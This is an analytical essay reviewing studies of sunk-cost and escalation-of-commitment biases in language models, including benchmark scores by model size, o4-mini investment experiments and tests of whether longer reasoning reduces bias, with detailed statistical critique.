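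As a baseline, Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picks answers at random. Its average scores on the 30 biases ranged from −0.05 to 0.04. Eight of the 20 models have escalation scores within 0.05 of zero, which random answers might also produce. The other 12 score between 0.07 and 0.17, and no model shows a clear reversed effect.

The larger models tend to score higher. Among the 14 models with disclosed sizes, the six with fewer than 10 billion parameters average 0.025 and the eight larger ones average 0.086. The rank correlation between size and score is about 0.67, where 1 would mean that the models fall in the same order by size as by score. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and several of the models come from the same developers.

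Comparing models from one family is a better test, because they usually share more of their training. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day, and the scores rise from 0.03 at 8 billion parameters to 0.15 at 70 billion, then fall to 0.09 at 405 billion. The larger model also scores higher in Gemma 2, WizardLM-2 and the Mistral pair. The order reverses in OpenAI's and Google's commercial models, where GPT-4o mini scores higher than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scores higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, there are only rumours about how much these models differ in size.

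A small model can score low without reasoning well about past decisions, because random answers push the score towards zero and small models answer more erratically. Llama 3.2 1B failed to choose an option in a third of its tests, and its average over the 30 biases was only 0.03, against 0.19 for Llama 3.1 70B. A model also has to follow the story well enough to identify who made the decision before that detail can influence its answer, so scores may rise with size partly because larger models understand the story better.

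This pattern doesn't show up in averages over all 30 biases. Malberg and colleagues plotted each model's average absolute bias against its size and capability and found no clear general correlation. But absolute bias ignores direction, so noise counts as bias. The random program, which has no bias, has the highest average absolute score, 0.54, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the models. A small model that answers erratically can therefore get the same absolute score as a large model that is consistently biased.

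Two other tests in the benchmark are relevant to failing investments. One measures the disposition effect, the human tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. All 20 models instead preferred to sell the losing asset, with an average score of −0.69. The other measures status-quo bias, where the average score of −0.42 also indicates a preference for change. The models seem quite ready to drop losing positions, and the escalation scores suggest only that they are slightly less ready when they chose the position themselves.

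Size also has a different effect on the disposition test. In the Llama models, the score falls from −0.10 at 1 billion parameters to −0.35 at 3 billion, −0.58 at 8 billion and −0.84 at 70 billion, then rises slightly to −0.81 at 405 billion. The larger models in this family therefore look more human on escalation but less human on selling losers.

### What CogBias can say about sunk costs

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of four families of biases from existing datasets. For the Judgment family, they used Malberg's 30,000 tests, which they describe as covering sunk cost, anchoring, base rates and the status quo. But the tests cover 30 biases, and the sunk-cost effect isn't one of them. Malberg's tests don't vary past spending, so their results aren't evidence that past spending keeps models in failing projects.

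Besides the escalation test, the closest candidate for a sunk-cost test is the test of mental accounting, which means treating money differently depending on what it was for. It follows Tversky and Kahneman's theatre-ticket experiment. In one version, the model has irrecoverably lost an investment and must say whether it would make the same investment again. In the other, it has lost the same amount on something unrelated and must say whether it would still make the investment.

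This mental-accounting test involves a past loss, but a high score would suggest the opposite of a sunk-cost effect. People who lose a ticket to a play are less willing to buy another than people who lose the same amount in cash, as if the play now cost twice as much.

The scores on this test are also uneven. GPT-4o scores 0.74 and GPT-4o mini 0.10, while Llama 3.1 scores 0.62 at 70 billion parameters and 0.01 at 405 billion. It is hard to draw any conclusion about size from these results.

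Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Their main results give one figure per model for the whole Judgment family, the average change from the control version to the treatment version on a scale of 0 to 100%. The changes were −4.3 points for GPT-4o mini, −7.7 for Llama and −2.7 for Qwen. These figures don't isolate sunk cost, and their sign is hard to interpret because some biases raise an answer and others lower it. The effects can cancel unless their directions are aligned first, as they are in Malberg's k.

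Huang and colleagues treat the control version as containing no bias trigger. This is another problem if the tests they count as sunk cost are Malberg's escalation tests, because the control in those tests is the version in which the model made the bad decision, so it contains the trigger.

They also tried to reduce the biases by changing the models' internal activity, which is called activation steering. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, on pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. They averaged the differences within the pairs to get a direction, then subtracted it from the activations while the model answered. For the Judgment family, this cut the bias score by an average of 27.9% across Llama and Qwen.

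This doesn't show that the models contain a sunk-cost direction that can be switched off. The Judgment prompts were about whether similar past cases predict future performance, and didn't mention money already spent. Random directions also reduced the bias score, and the directions learned from the prompts did only 1.6% better. Steering Qwen on the Judgment family also lowered its scores on general ability tests by 19 points.

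### Forty-five models and eight other biases

Knipper and colleagues give the most detailed figures on size, but they cover anchoring, availability, confirmation, framing, interpretation, overattribution, prospect theory and representativeness rather than sunk cost. The prospect-theory questions are the closest to a sunk-cost test, since they test whether a model refuses a favourable gamble to avoid a possible loss. But that loss is still in the future, so a model is right to consider it, unlike a sunk cost.

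They score a model's resistance to bias as one minus the share of its answers that show the bias. The Qwen2.5 models give the clearest view of size, because seven of them belong to the same generation:

| Parameters (billions) | Average over eight biases | Availability | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.645 | 0.296 | 0.428 |
| 1.5 | 0.456 | 0.493 | 0.132 | 0.472 |
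| 3 | 0.595 | 0.682 | 0.348 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.611 | 0.799 | 0.358 | 0.470 |
| 14 | 0.663 | 0.929 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 32 | 0.694 | 0.952 | 0.602 | 0.401 |
| 72 | 0.694 | 0.980 | 0.558 | 0.405 |

The average rises steadily up to 32 billion parameters and then stops rising, but the separate biases behave differently. Availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, almost disappears in the largest model. Representativeness, which means judging by resemblance to a stereotype, is slightly worse at 72 billion parameters than at half a billion. Predicting representativeness from the average alone would have given the wrong direction, so the average is a poor guide to sunk cost, which nobody measured in this set.

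The claim about models above 32 billion parameters is also unclear. The abstract says that larger size can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", which is a frequency, while the conclusion says that it can reduce susceptibility "by up to 39.5%", which is an amount. Only five of the 45 models have a disclosed size above 32 billion, and four of those are versions of Meta's Llama at 70 billion. Their average resistance is 0.73, below the 0.776 of Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters.

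Knipper and colleagues also name o4-mini and GPT-4.1 among their larger models. These two have the highest averages, 0.822 and 0.821, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed their sizes, so it isn't safe to credit their results to having more parameters.

These results seem to conflict with Malberg's escalation scores, where the larger models did somewhat worse. This is partly because they concern different biases, and partly because they are scored differently. A model that picks at random between a biased and an unbiased answer shows the bias half the time, so its resistance score is 0.5. On Malberg's measure, the same random answers average out to about zero, the same score as an unbiased model. If a larger model replaces random answers with careful ones, its resistance score rises, but its escalation score may stay near zero, or rise if the model has picked up the human tendency to escalate.

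For this reason, a sunk-cost question with only one version would be misleading about the effect of model size. Suppose a small model chooses at random and continues a failing project half the time, whether or not it has already spent money on the project. A large model continues in 20% of runs with past spending and in 5% without. The large model has a sunk-cost effect of 15 percentage points, and the small model has none. But if the test included only the version with past spending, the large model would look much less biased. The small model still wastes more money, because it continues failing projects more often.

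Bini and colleagues (2026) found that larger models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences and more rational ones in tasks about beliefs. It's unclear which pattern the sunk-cost effect should follow, because past spending can affect both preferences and beliefs. People might finish the radar-blank plane because they hate to waste the 9 million dollars already spent, which is a preference, or because they believe the spending makes success more likely. Arkes and Blumer's students did give the plane a better chance of success when the company had already invested.

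The finding of Bini and colleagues suggests that the sunk-cost effect would grow with model size if it comes mainly from a dislike of waste, and shrink if it comes mainly from inflated hopes. To check which, a researcher could ask for the chance of success in both versions, then rerun the test with that chance stated.

### Size, training and release date

Larger and smaller models usually differ in more than size, because developers use different training data and instruction-tuning methods and change both over time. The three smallest models in Malberg's set all came out in September 2024, so a comparison of early and late releases would partly be a comparison of large and small models.

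Models of similar size still differ greatly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are almost the same size and came out two months apart, yet their escalation scores are 0.15 and 0.04. This 0.11 gap is larger than the gap between the average scores for small and large models.

Knipper and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, which allows a cleaner comparison because it has the same number of parameters as the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B's average resistance is 0.800, compared with 0.694 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.714 for QwQ's preview version, which is also the same size. Changes in training therefore raised resistance by about 0.09 to 0.11 here, while going from 32 to 72 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 did not raise it.

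Reasoning training doesn't always help this much. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version, based on Qwen, scores 0.780, well above Qwen2.5-32B. But the 70-billion version, based on Llama, scores 0.738, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B at 0.740, and the 7-billion version is no better than the ordinary Qwen of that size.

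Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning models improve on framing but not comparably on the other biases. The framing gains are the most striking. At 14 billion parameters, the score rises from 0.365 for Qwen2.5 to 0.826 for the R1 version. But their figures are slightly more favorable to reasoning models than their conclusion, since QwQ-32B also beats Qwen2.5-32B by 0.19 on representativeness and 0.17 on interpreting ambiguous events.

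On a framing question, a model that writes out its reasoning can convert an 11% death rate into an 89% survival rate. Reasoning might also help on a sunk-cost question that states the remaining cost and return, since the model can do a similar calculation. But in Malberg's escalation test, the model has to decide how much to trust new evidence about an old decision, and it can't calculate whether 60% or 80% is the right answer.

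These models are also old. All of Malberg's date from 2024, and the newest in Knipper's set, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025. The levelling-off at 32 billion parameters reflects how developers trained models in those years, and a later model of the same size may do better or worse.

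## Staw's investment task given to o4-mini

Malberg's escalation test establishes responsibility with one sentence stating that the model made the earlier decision. Barkett and colleagues instead used Staw's two-stage task, in which the model chooses one of two divisions to fund and later splits a second sum between them. They gave the task to o4-mini, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers.

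The research group Barkett leads at the Columbia AI Alignment Club released the work in August 2025. Barkett and colleagues call it the first investigation of escalation of commitment in language models, although Malberg's benchmark had included an escalation test the year before. Their work has four studies and 6,500 trials, and it copies the human experiment much more closely than Malberg's test did.

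| Study | Role of the model | Trials | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investor | 2,000 | Little money for the failing division, whoever chose it |
| 2 | Adviser to a vice president | 2,000 | No support for reinvesting after bad results |
| 3 | Two models deciding together | 500 | Escalation in 99.2% of cases between peers and 46.2% under a hierarchy |
| 4 | Executive with a personal stake | 2,000 | 68.95% of the budget for the failing division |

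Barkett and colleagues conclude that language models escalate commitment under social or personal pressure but not otherwise. Study 1 supports fairly well the claim that they don't escalate without such pressure. The evidence that they do escalate under pressure comes from Studies 3 and 4, and it is much weaker than the percentages make it look.

### Less money after its own bad choice

Study 1 has 500 runs in each of Staw's four conditions. The table shows how much of the second investment, $20 million, o4-mini gave on average to the division that had received the first.

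| Results of the first investment | The model chose the division | A predecessor chose it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million | −$0.53 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million | +$0.22 million |

The first row tests for escalation, and o4-mini gave a failing division 0.53 million less if it had chosen that division itself. The effect is the reverse of Staw's, whose students gave the most money in the condition where o4-mini gave the least. The difference is small, at 2.65% of the budget. Going from bad results to good ones changed the allocation by about 9.4 million, almost 18 times as much.

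Having made the first decision seems to make o4-mini slightly more responsive to results, both good and bad. After a bad first choice, the division that was doing better got an average of 15.35 million if the model had made that choice and 14.82 million if a predecessor had. After a good first choice, shown in the second row, the averages were 14.41 and 14.19 million. One possible reason is that a model that has already compared the two divisions to make the first choice has more material about their earnings in its context, but this is a guess that the averages alone can't confirm.

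Whether a gap of 0.53 million is larger than chance would produce depends on how much the answers vary within each cell. With 500 runs per cell, the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the standard deviation is below about 4.3 million. The gap of 0.22 million in the second row is significant only if the standard deviation is below about 1.8 million.

The initial preference that complicates Staw's result can't explain a reversal, but there is another selection problem. If the model chooses one division far more often than the other, the two columns of the table compare different divisions as well as different decision-makers.

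Suppose o4-mini always picks Consumer Products, while the predecessor picks each division half the time, and the model gives a failing Consumer Products 4.65 million and a failing Industrial Products 5.71 million, whoever chose them. The average after a predecessor's choice is then 5.18 million, as in the table, even though responsibility has no effect. Giving the predecessor the same choices that the model made in its own runs would solve this problem. In the Polish replication of Staw's experiment, Białek and colleagues found no evidence that their participants favoured one type of product. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time is more likely to have this problem than a group of people.

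Barkett and colleagues describe the behaviour in Study 1 as strong cost-benefit logic. The model did track performance, but Staw's vignette makes that easy. A bad result means that the chosen division is still losing money while the other has started to make a profit. The figures all favour the other division, although, as in Staw's experiment, they don't show how much the failing division should get.

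The comparison with people also depends on the sample. Participants in the Polish replication also favoured the better performer, but performance explained only about 1.6% of the variation in their allocations after setting aside the other factors, and 11% of them split the money evenly. Compared with this group, o4-mini differs mainly in how strongly it responds to results, and only slightly in its small responsibility effect.

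Some people also cut funding to their own failing choice, and Singer and Singer found that this was related to personality. The participants who cut were "externals", who believe that outside forces largely determine what happens to them, and "sensitizers", who dwell on threats instead of pushing them out of mind. The study had no comparison group, though, so these participants may simply have been responding to bad results.

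### An adviser who backs one plan in four

In Study 2, a first investment in one division has gone well or badly. A vice president proposes either to reinvest in that division or to move the money to the other one, and o4-mini is asked whether it supports the proposal. When the first investment had gone badly, the model supported reinvestment in 0 of 500 cases.

Barkett and colleagues also report an overall "escalation support" rate of 26%. This is the average over all 2,000 cases and counts agreement with every kind of plan, including plans to take money out of a division, so it doesn't measure how often the model gave bad advice.

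| Results so far | Vice president's plan | Cases supported, out of 500 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Reinvest | 0 | 0% |
| Bad | Move the money | 63 | 12.6% |
| Good | Reinvest | 28 | 5.6% |
| Good | Move the money | 429 | 85.8% |

Study 2 has 520 supported cases out of 2,000, or 26%. In 492 of them, o4-mini agreed with moving the money, which is the opposite of escalation. In the other 28, it agreed with reinvesting in a division that was doing well, which isn't escalation either, so the rate of support for escalation is zero.

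The two middle rates follow from the others and from the paper's analysis of variance, a calculation that splits the variation in a set of answers among its possible causes. Count each answer as 1 if the model supported the plan and 0 if it didn't. With 500 cases in each of four cells, the amount of variation due to a factor (its sum of squares) is 500 × d², where d is the difference in average support between the two levels of that factor. For good against bad results, Barkett and colleagues give a sum of squares of 77.62, so d is √(77.62/500), or 0.394. Call the support for moving money after bad results x and the support for reinvesting after good results y. Then

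(y + 0.858)/2 − (0 + x)/2 = 0.394

which makes x larger than y by 0.07. The four rates must also average 0.26, so x and y add up to 0.182. That gives 12.6% and 5.6%. As a check, these four rates imply a leftover variation of 142.41 within the cells, which is exactly the figure in the paper.

The zero is less impressive alongside the other three rates. The adviser hardly ever supported reinvesting, even in a division that had done well, where it agreed in only 28 of 500 cases. Its support was therefore less than 6 points higher after good results than after bad ones, and the zero after bad results is close to a floor effect.

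o4-mini rarely supported leaving a failing division either, doing so in one case in eight. It supported leaving a successful division 85.8% of the time, so a general tendency to split the money is hard to accept as the explanation. Its own allocations in Study 1 were closer to three-quarters and one-quarter, but if the plans put the whole sum into one division, that tendency should have lowered its support for leaving either kind of division.

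That figure is hard to reconcile with Study 1, where the same model left more than 14 of 20 million dollars with a successful division. Swapped labels would not explain the discrepancy. A sensible adviser would support two of the four plans, reinvesting after good results and leaving after bad ones. The model gave high support to only one plan, so at least one sensible plan gets low support however the rows are relabeled. Perhaps the wording of that one proposal made it sound attractive for some other reason, which the transcripts might show.

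Even if its findings were cleaner, Study 2 would provide little evidence about commitment, because neither factor in its analysis, the past results or the plan, changes whose decision the model is reviewing. A test of whether an adviser escalates would have the model recommend the first investment in some runs and inherit another adviser's recommendation in others, then compare its advice after those investments failed.

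### Two models deciding together

In Study 3, two models discuss what to do after an investment they are responsible for has gone badly. In the hierarchical version, one model acts as a vice president, who takes advice from the other and then decides alone. In the peer version, the two decide jointly. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 115 of 249 hierarchical cases and 249 of 251 peer cases. They warn that having several models deliberate together may amplify a bias that one would expect them to correct in each other.

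The warning depends on what counts as escalation. Barkett and colleagues classify each discussion in Study 3 as escalation or not, but they don't say in the results for that study what allocation counts as escalation. They also report the average share of the money that went to Consumer Products.

| | Hierarchy | Peers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions | 249 | 251 | 500 |
| Labelled as escalation | 46.2% | 99.2% | 72.8% |
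| Reported mean share for Consumer Products | 0.462 | 0.992 | 0.487 |

The last row cannot be right. The two groups are almost the same size, so if their averages are 0.462 and 0.992, the overall average is 0.728, not the reported 0.487. An average of 0.487 over 500 discussions adds up to 243.5, but the peer discussions alone would contribute 0.992 × 251, or 249. The hierarchical group's allocations to Consumer Products would therefore have to add up to a negative number.

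The two group averages are identical to the two escalation rates, so someone probably copied the rates into the wrong column. The overall average share, 0.487 with a standard deviation of 0.369, looks genuine because it agrees with the reported gap between the two divisions' allocations. Barkett and colleagues give that gap as 12.70 million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 7.54 million, so the average squared gap is 12.70² + 7.54², or 218.1. With 20 million to divide, the gap in millions is 40 times the distance of the share from one half, so its average square should be 1,600 × (0.369² + 0.013²), which is also 218.1. The overall figures for Study 3 evidently come from the same set of allocations.

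These figures also show that, if Consumer Products was the failing division every time, the "escalation" label cannot follow the natural rule of giving more than half the money to the failing division. Consumer Products received 0.52 million less than Industrial Products on average, while the average gap, regardless of direction, was 12.70 million. The discussions that favoured Industrial Products must therefore account for (12.70 + 0.52)/2, or 6.61 million, of the average gap. The gap in a single discussion can be at most 20 million, so at least 33% of the discussions, or about 165 out of 500, gave more to Industrial Products. The rule would label all of these "no escalation", but only 136 discussions have that label.

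So either the failing division varied from one discussion to the next, or the label follows some other rule. If the division varied because the models chose it themselves, as in Study 1, the natural rule could still be right. In that case, the share for Consumer Products would not measure escalation, and even a correct version of the last row would not help. The average amount given to the failing division under each arrangement would be the useful figure, and it could be compared with the 4.65 million that a single model gave.

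A more worrying discrepancy is that Barkett and colleagues give about 68 as the number of escalations expected in each group if the arrangement made no difference. With 364 escalations in total, the expected number is about 182 in each. Sixty-eight is half of 136, the number of cases *without* escalation. If 136 were really the number of escalations, the rates would be 53.8% under the hierarchy (134 of 249) and 0.8% between peers (2 of 251), which would reverse the headline finding.

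The significance test can't settle this, because its chi-square statistic of 174.77 matches the counts in the table but would be the same whichever outcome one calls escalation. The discussion of the results doesn't settle it either, because Barkett and colleagues first describe Studies 1 to 3 as showing rational decisions and systematic withdrawal from the worse option, then describe near-universal escalation in Study 3. The abstract, the table and the text on peers all give the same direction, so the most likely explanation is a harmless mistake in which someone read the expected counts from the wrong column of the software's output. Still, anyone who wants to cite the 99.2% should first check the allocations behind it.

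If the direction is correct, the peer arrangement had a large effect on o4-mini's choices. Agreeableness may be part of the reason, but a model that goes along with its partner only copies the first speaker's choice. If first speakers proposed staying with the failing division in a quarter of discussions, and their partners always agreed, the joint rate would be a quarter. For the joint rate to reach 99%, something in the peer prompt must also have pushed first speakers towards proposing that division. Perhaps being told to decide jointly made both models treat the earlier choice as something they already agreed on. Alternating which model speaks first, and recording its proposal before the other replies, would separate the prompt's effect on the first proposal from the partner's tendency to agree.

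Showing that the result is escalation would also take more experimental conditions. Every discussion in Study 3 followed a bad result from the models' own decision. Two peers might have supported the old division just as often if a predecessor had chosen it, in which case responsibility would not explain their support. The experiment fairly compares two ways of organising a decision, but it uses only one wording of each, so the difference could come from an incidental phrase in either prompt.

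### An executive with stock options

Study 4 replaces the two-stage task with a prompt that casts o4-mini as an executive who has championed Division A. The division is underperforming, and the executive's professional identity, career and stock options depend on it. The model has to divide $50 million. Over 2,000 trials, it gave Division A an average of 68.95%, or about $34.5 million. In 97.45% of trials, the share fell into the paper's "high" or "very high" escalation categories, which start at 60%.

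These 2,000 answers vary less than one would expect. The 25th percentile and the median are both 64.61%, and the 75th percentile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least a quarter of the trials gave exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter gave exactly 83.60%. These shares, about 32.3 and 41.8 million dollars, would be strange amounts for a person to choose. They look more like the output of a calculation on numbers in the prompt, or of the script that extracted the answers, than like 2,000 separate judgements about how much to favour a division. In either case, the narrow margin of error that Barkett and colleagues report, less than half a percentage point, is a poor guide to how o4-mini would respond to a slightly different story.

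Barkett and colleagues read the result as proof that models can escalate when identity and pressure are strong enough. But they tested only one version of the task, in which the executive has ties to Division A, so there's no way to tell how much of the 68.95% is due to those ties. They compare it with an even split of 50%, which they call neutral. An even split is neutral only if the two divisions have equal prospects, and the premise is that one is doing worse. An outsider might also give Division A 69% if the story makes it sound like a promising turnaround, or 10% if the story makes it sound hopeless, in which case the effect would be far larger than the 19 points in the paper.

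A second test has a similar problem. It compares the number of trials in four categories of escalation with an equal split of 500 in each, as if chance would produce that split. Shares drawn at random would not fall equally into the categories, because the categories differ in width. The lowest runs from 0 to 40%, and the "high" category only from 60 to 74%. Barkett and colleagues then say that the identity framing accounts for about 44% of the variation in behaviour. It can't account for any variation within this study, because every trial had the same framing.

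In Study 1, o4-mini gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money, and Barkett and colleagues describe the Study 4 result as a dramatic reversal by comparison. But Study 1 is only a rough control, because the budget, story, role, personal stakes and number of decisions all changed between the two studies. Any of these changes, not only identity, could explain part of the difference.

The second difficulty is that o4-mini made no earlier decision. It only reads that its character championed Division A, much as the models in Malberg's benchmark read that they had made a choice. This doesn't rule out escalation. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* found that students could escalate without being responsible for the outcome, and in the usual historical example, American policy in Vietnam under Johnson, the administration had inherited the commitment. But Study 4 measures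 how o4-mini portrays a person who made an earlier choice, so it can't show whether the model's own past choices influence it, which Studies 1 to 3 were designed to test.

The model may simply have been playing its role, since a convincing portrayal of an executive who has staked a career on a division would have the executive defend it. Even brief personas changed the answers completely in Bose's experiment, and the role in Study 4 is far more detailed than the short personality instructions that other researchers have tried. Study 4 therefore shows little about how a model would manage a budget without a role to play.

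The third difficulty seems to me the most serious, as it would remain even with a control group and a real first decision. The character gains from funding Division A. Suppose each $1 million put into Division A returns $0.9 million to the company, and each $1 million put into Division B returns $1.3 million. The executive's options pay 2% of whatever Division A returns and nothing on Division B. Putting all $50 million into A would return $20 million less to the company than putting it all into B, but it would earn the executive $0.9 million. An executive who cared only about their own money would fund A, even if nobody had spent anything on it before.

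Economists call this an agency problem, meaning that the person who decides has different interests from the people who own the money. It can waste as much as escalation does. But the executive is responding to a future payoff, so it isn't a sunk-cost effect, and from the executive's point of view it isn't a mistake.

Real managers stay in failing projects partly to protect their careers and reputations, and much of the management literature counts such cases as escalation whatever the motive. On that broad definition, Study 4 by Barkett and colleagues does show a model escalating, provided that Division A really was the worse investment. It is harder to justify calling this a bias inherited from people, because o4-mini may simply have worked out what the character stood to gain.

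The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Hiding a project's history should help if past decisions are biasing the model, but it will do nothing if the model is responding to the interests that its role gives it. In that case, the remedy is to leave the stock options out of the prompt. Barkett and colleagues advise caution about giving models detailed professional identities, which seems sensible under either explanation. They also admit that their scenario is extreme and may not resemble the way companies typically use models.

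Four versions of the story would separate the two explanations. The executive either championed Division A or has just arrived from another company, and either holds options that depend on Division A or has a fixed salary. The divisions' prospects stay the same throughout. If the newcomer with options gives Division A 69% and the long-standing champion on a fixed salary gives it 25%, the financial stake explains the allocation. If the results are reversed, the executive's history with the division explains it. With 500 runs of each version, spread over a few dozen wordings, the experiment would need no more trials than Study 4 used.

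## Whether more reasoning reduces the bias

In Staw's task, o4-mini gave slightly less money to a failing division if it had chosen that division itself. Barkett and colleagues had no version of o4-mini that answers without writing out its reasoning first, so they couldn't test whether the reasoning caused this result. Obada Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, released in October 2026, comes closer to such a test. Kraishan gave 30 vignettes to seven models from four families, with different limits on how much reasoning they could do, and made 12,350 calls. The vignettes come from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, with five each for anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation and escalation of commitment. None of the escalation vignettes varies past spending, so the results don't bear directly on the sunk-cost effect.

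### Why thinking might help

Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish fast, intuitive judgement from slow, effortful reasoning. The usual example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer for the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Checking gives the right answer, 5 cents. According to these theories, many classic biases are quick answers that nobody checked. If a reasoning model's thinking works the same way, its biases should weaken as it thinks for longer. Kraishan tested this prediction.

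*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed, because more reasoning can reduce biases overall but models that reason heavily still make systematic errors. Knipper and colleagues had found that reasoning helped most clearly with framing.

More reasoning may help less with escalation, since there is no correct rating to calculate. Any bias would be a difference between the model's ratings for its own decision and for a colleague's, and the model is never shown both versions together. Longer reasoning helps only if it leads the model to consider whether it matters who made the decision. It might even make the bias worse, since self-justification is one of the main explanations for escalation in people, and a model that reasons longer about why it made a decision has more opportunity to justify it.

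### Requested and actual thinking

Kraishan paired each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the counterpart is the same model with thinking switched off, so the weights are the same. Thinking can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with separate models from the same developers. The count of seven includes Claude twice, with and without thinking.

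Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. A limit only caps the number of tokens, and its effect depends on the model and on the service that relays the request. Kraishan sent every call through one such service, and the limits worked as intended for only one model family. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest cell average in the experiment.

| Reasoning model | Counterpart | Same weights? | Thinking tokens used | What the limit did |
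|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Itself, thinking off | Yes | 0 to 805 | A higher limit led to more thinking, well below the limit |
| GPT-5.1 | Itself, thinking off | Yes | 0 to 225 | Every positive limit gave the same effort setting |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | No | 707 to 2,807 | Nothing |
| Qwen3, thinking version | Qwen3-Instruct | No | 534 to 3,440 | Nothing |

GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 thinking tokens, or less than a hundred words, at each positive limit. Claude averaged at most 620, even when it could have used 8,192. Because GPT-5.1 thought for about the same length each time, the flat line in its bias from a limit of 1,024 to 8,192 does not show that eight times as much thinking makes no difference. Kraishan therefore measured deliberation by the tokens each call actually used, and recommends that other researchers report them too.

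This is the right measure, but it loses part of the advantage of an experiment. Long and short runs differ in nothing else when the researcher controls the amount of thinking, but when the model controls it, the long runs may be the ones where the story was harder to interpret. Kraishan's analysis adjusts for differences between items, so a confusing story that takes longer to think about doesn't make thinking look less effective. But DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 didn't stay within the limits, so the remaining variation in thinking within an item is probably mostly chance.

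### Scoring an escalation item

Kraishan collected ten answers to each version of an item at temperature 1, averaged them and calculated a signed score:

s = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) / range of the scale

As in Malberg's formula, k is +1 or −1 and is supposed to make the score positive when a model shifts in the same direction as humans.

Here is an invented item in the style of the benchmark. A logistics manager has moved all deliveries to a new carrier, and late deliveries have since doubled. The model rates how strongly it intends to change this decision, on a scale from 0% to 100%. In the control version the model made the decision, and in the treatment version a colleague did. Suppose the model averages 64% for its own decision and 57% for the colleague's. The difference is −7 points out of 100, so with k = +1 the score is −0.07. The score is negative because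 the model is more willing to change its own decision, whereas a person with the bias would be more willing to change the colleague's. If the averages were swapped, the score would be +0.07.

Unlike Malberg's formula, Kraishan's divides by the whole range, so a score of 0.07 on this test always means 7 percentage points.

### No reliable gain

Kraishan's main comparison used the absolute value of each score. Averaged over the 30 items, it was 0.031 higher for the reasoning models than for their counterparts (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). The estimated bias was higher for the reasoning models in all four families, but the overall interval includes zero, and Kraishan doesn't claim a difference.

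The pooled figure is very weak evidence about escalation, because only five of the 30 items test it. If thinking removed an escalation effect of 0.07 and changed nothing else, the average over all the items would fall by 0.07 × 5/30, or about 0.012, which is much smaller than the margin of error.

More varied answers also raise this score, as they did Malberg's absolute scores. Suppose a model's ratings don't depend on who made the decision but have a standard deviation of 15 points. Two averages of ten such ratings will differ by about 5 points by chance, giving a score of roughly 0.05. If thinking makes a model's answers more varied, its score will rise even if its bias doesn't, and the rise could easily be as large as 0.031.

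Kraishan also checked whether each reasoning model's bias shrank as it used more thinking tokens, and found no reliable decline in any of them. The only significant change in the size of the bias was in GPT-5.1, where it rose by about 0.008 with each doubling of tokens. Because GPT-5.1 used the same amount of thinking at every limit above zero, this result only compares no thinking with a little thinking. Separate tests of the six biases, including escalation, also found no reliable trend.

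The lack of a reliable decline is stronger evidence against a benefit for some models than for others. Claude's score rose by an estimated 0.003 per doubling, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.002 to +0.008, so any benefit is probably small. Qwen3's score fell by an estimated 0.066 per doubling, but its interval runs from a decline of about 0.17 to an increase of about 0.04. DeepSeek-R1's estimate is close to zero, but its interval extends roughly 0.1 in each direction. The evidence against a benefit therefore comes almost entirely from Claude and GPT-5.1, which did the least thinking. More thinking might have made the other two models, which thought for longest, much less biased or somewhat more biased without the experiment detecting it.

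A one-line instruction may have reduced anchoring more than reasoning did. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the average anchoring score fell by 0.015, or about 9%. It fell on all five anchoring items, although the result narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Kraishan tried the instruction only on anchoring. A similar instruction for escalation would ask the model what it would recommend if somebody else had made the decision.

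### Readier to reverse its own decisions

The average escalation score was −0.070, and the score was negative in all seven models, both reasoning and non-reasoning. Taken at face value, the models were about 7 percentage points more likely to reverse a decision they had supposedly made themselves than one made by somebody else. o4-mini showed a small reversal in the same direction in Staw's task.

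Kraishan calls the result "directional" rather than established because it rests on only five items. The p-value is about .049 before correction for testing six biases and .197 after. The reported 95% interval, −0.119 to −0.031, is probably too narrow, as bootstrap intervals tend to be with so few items. A bootstrap repeatedly redraws the five items at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average. A standard interval that allows for the small sample runs from −0.14 to almost exactly zero.

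All seven models were tested on the same five stories, so the choice of stories alone could put all their scores on the same side of zero, though Kraishan argues that it would not. If two of the stories make the other decision-maker sound senior or well informed, every model may be less likely to overrule that person, which would lower every score. Adding stories would help much more than adding models. Malberg's benchmark contains 1,000 escalation tests, and using just 20 of them would reduce the margin of error from 0.07 to about 0.026 if they varied as much as these five.

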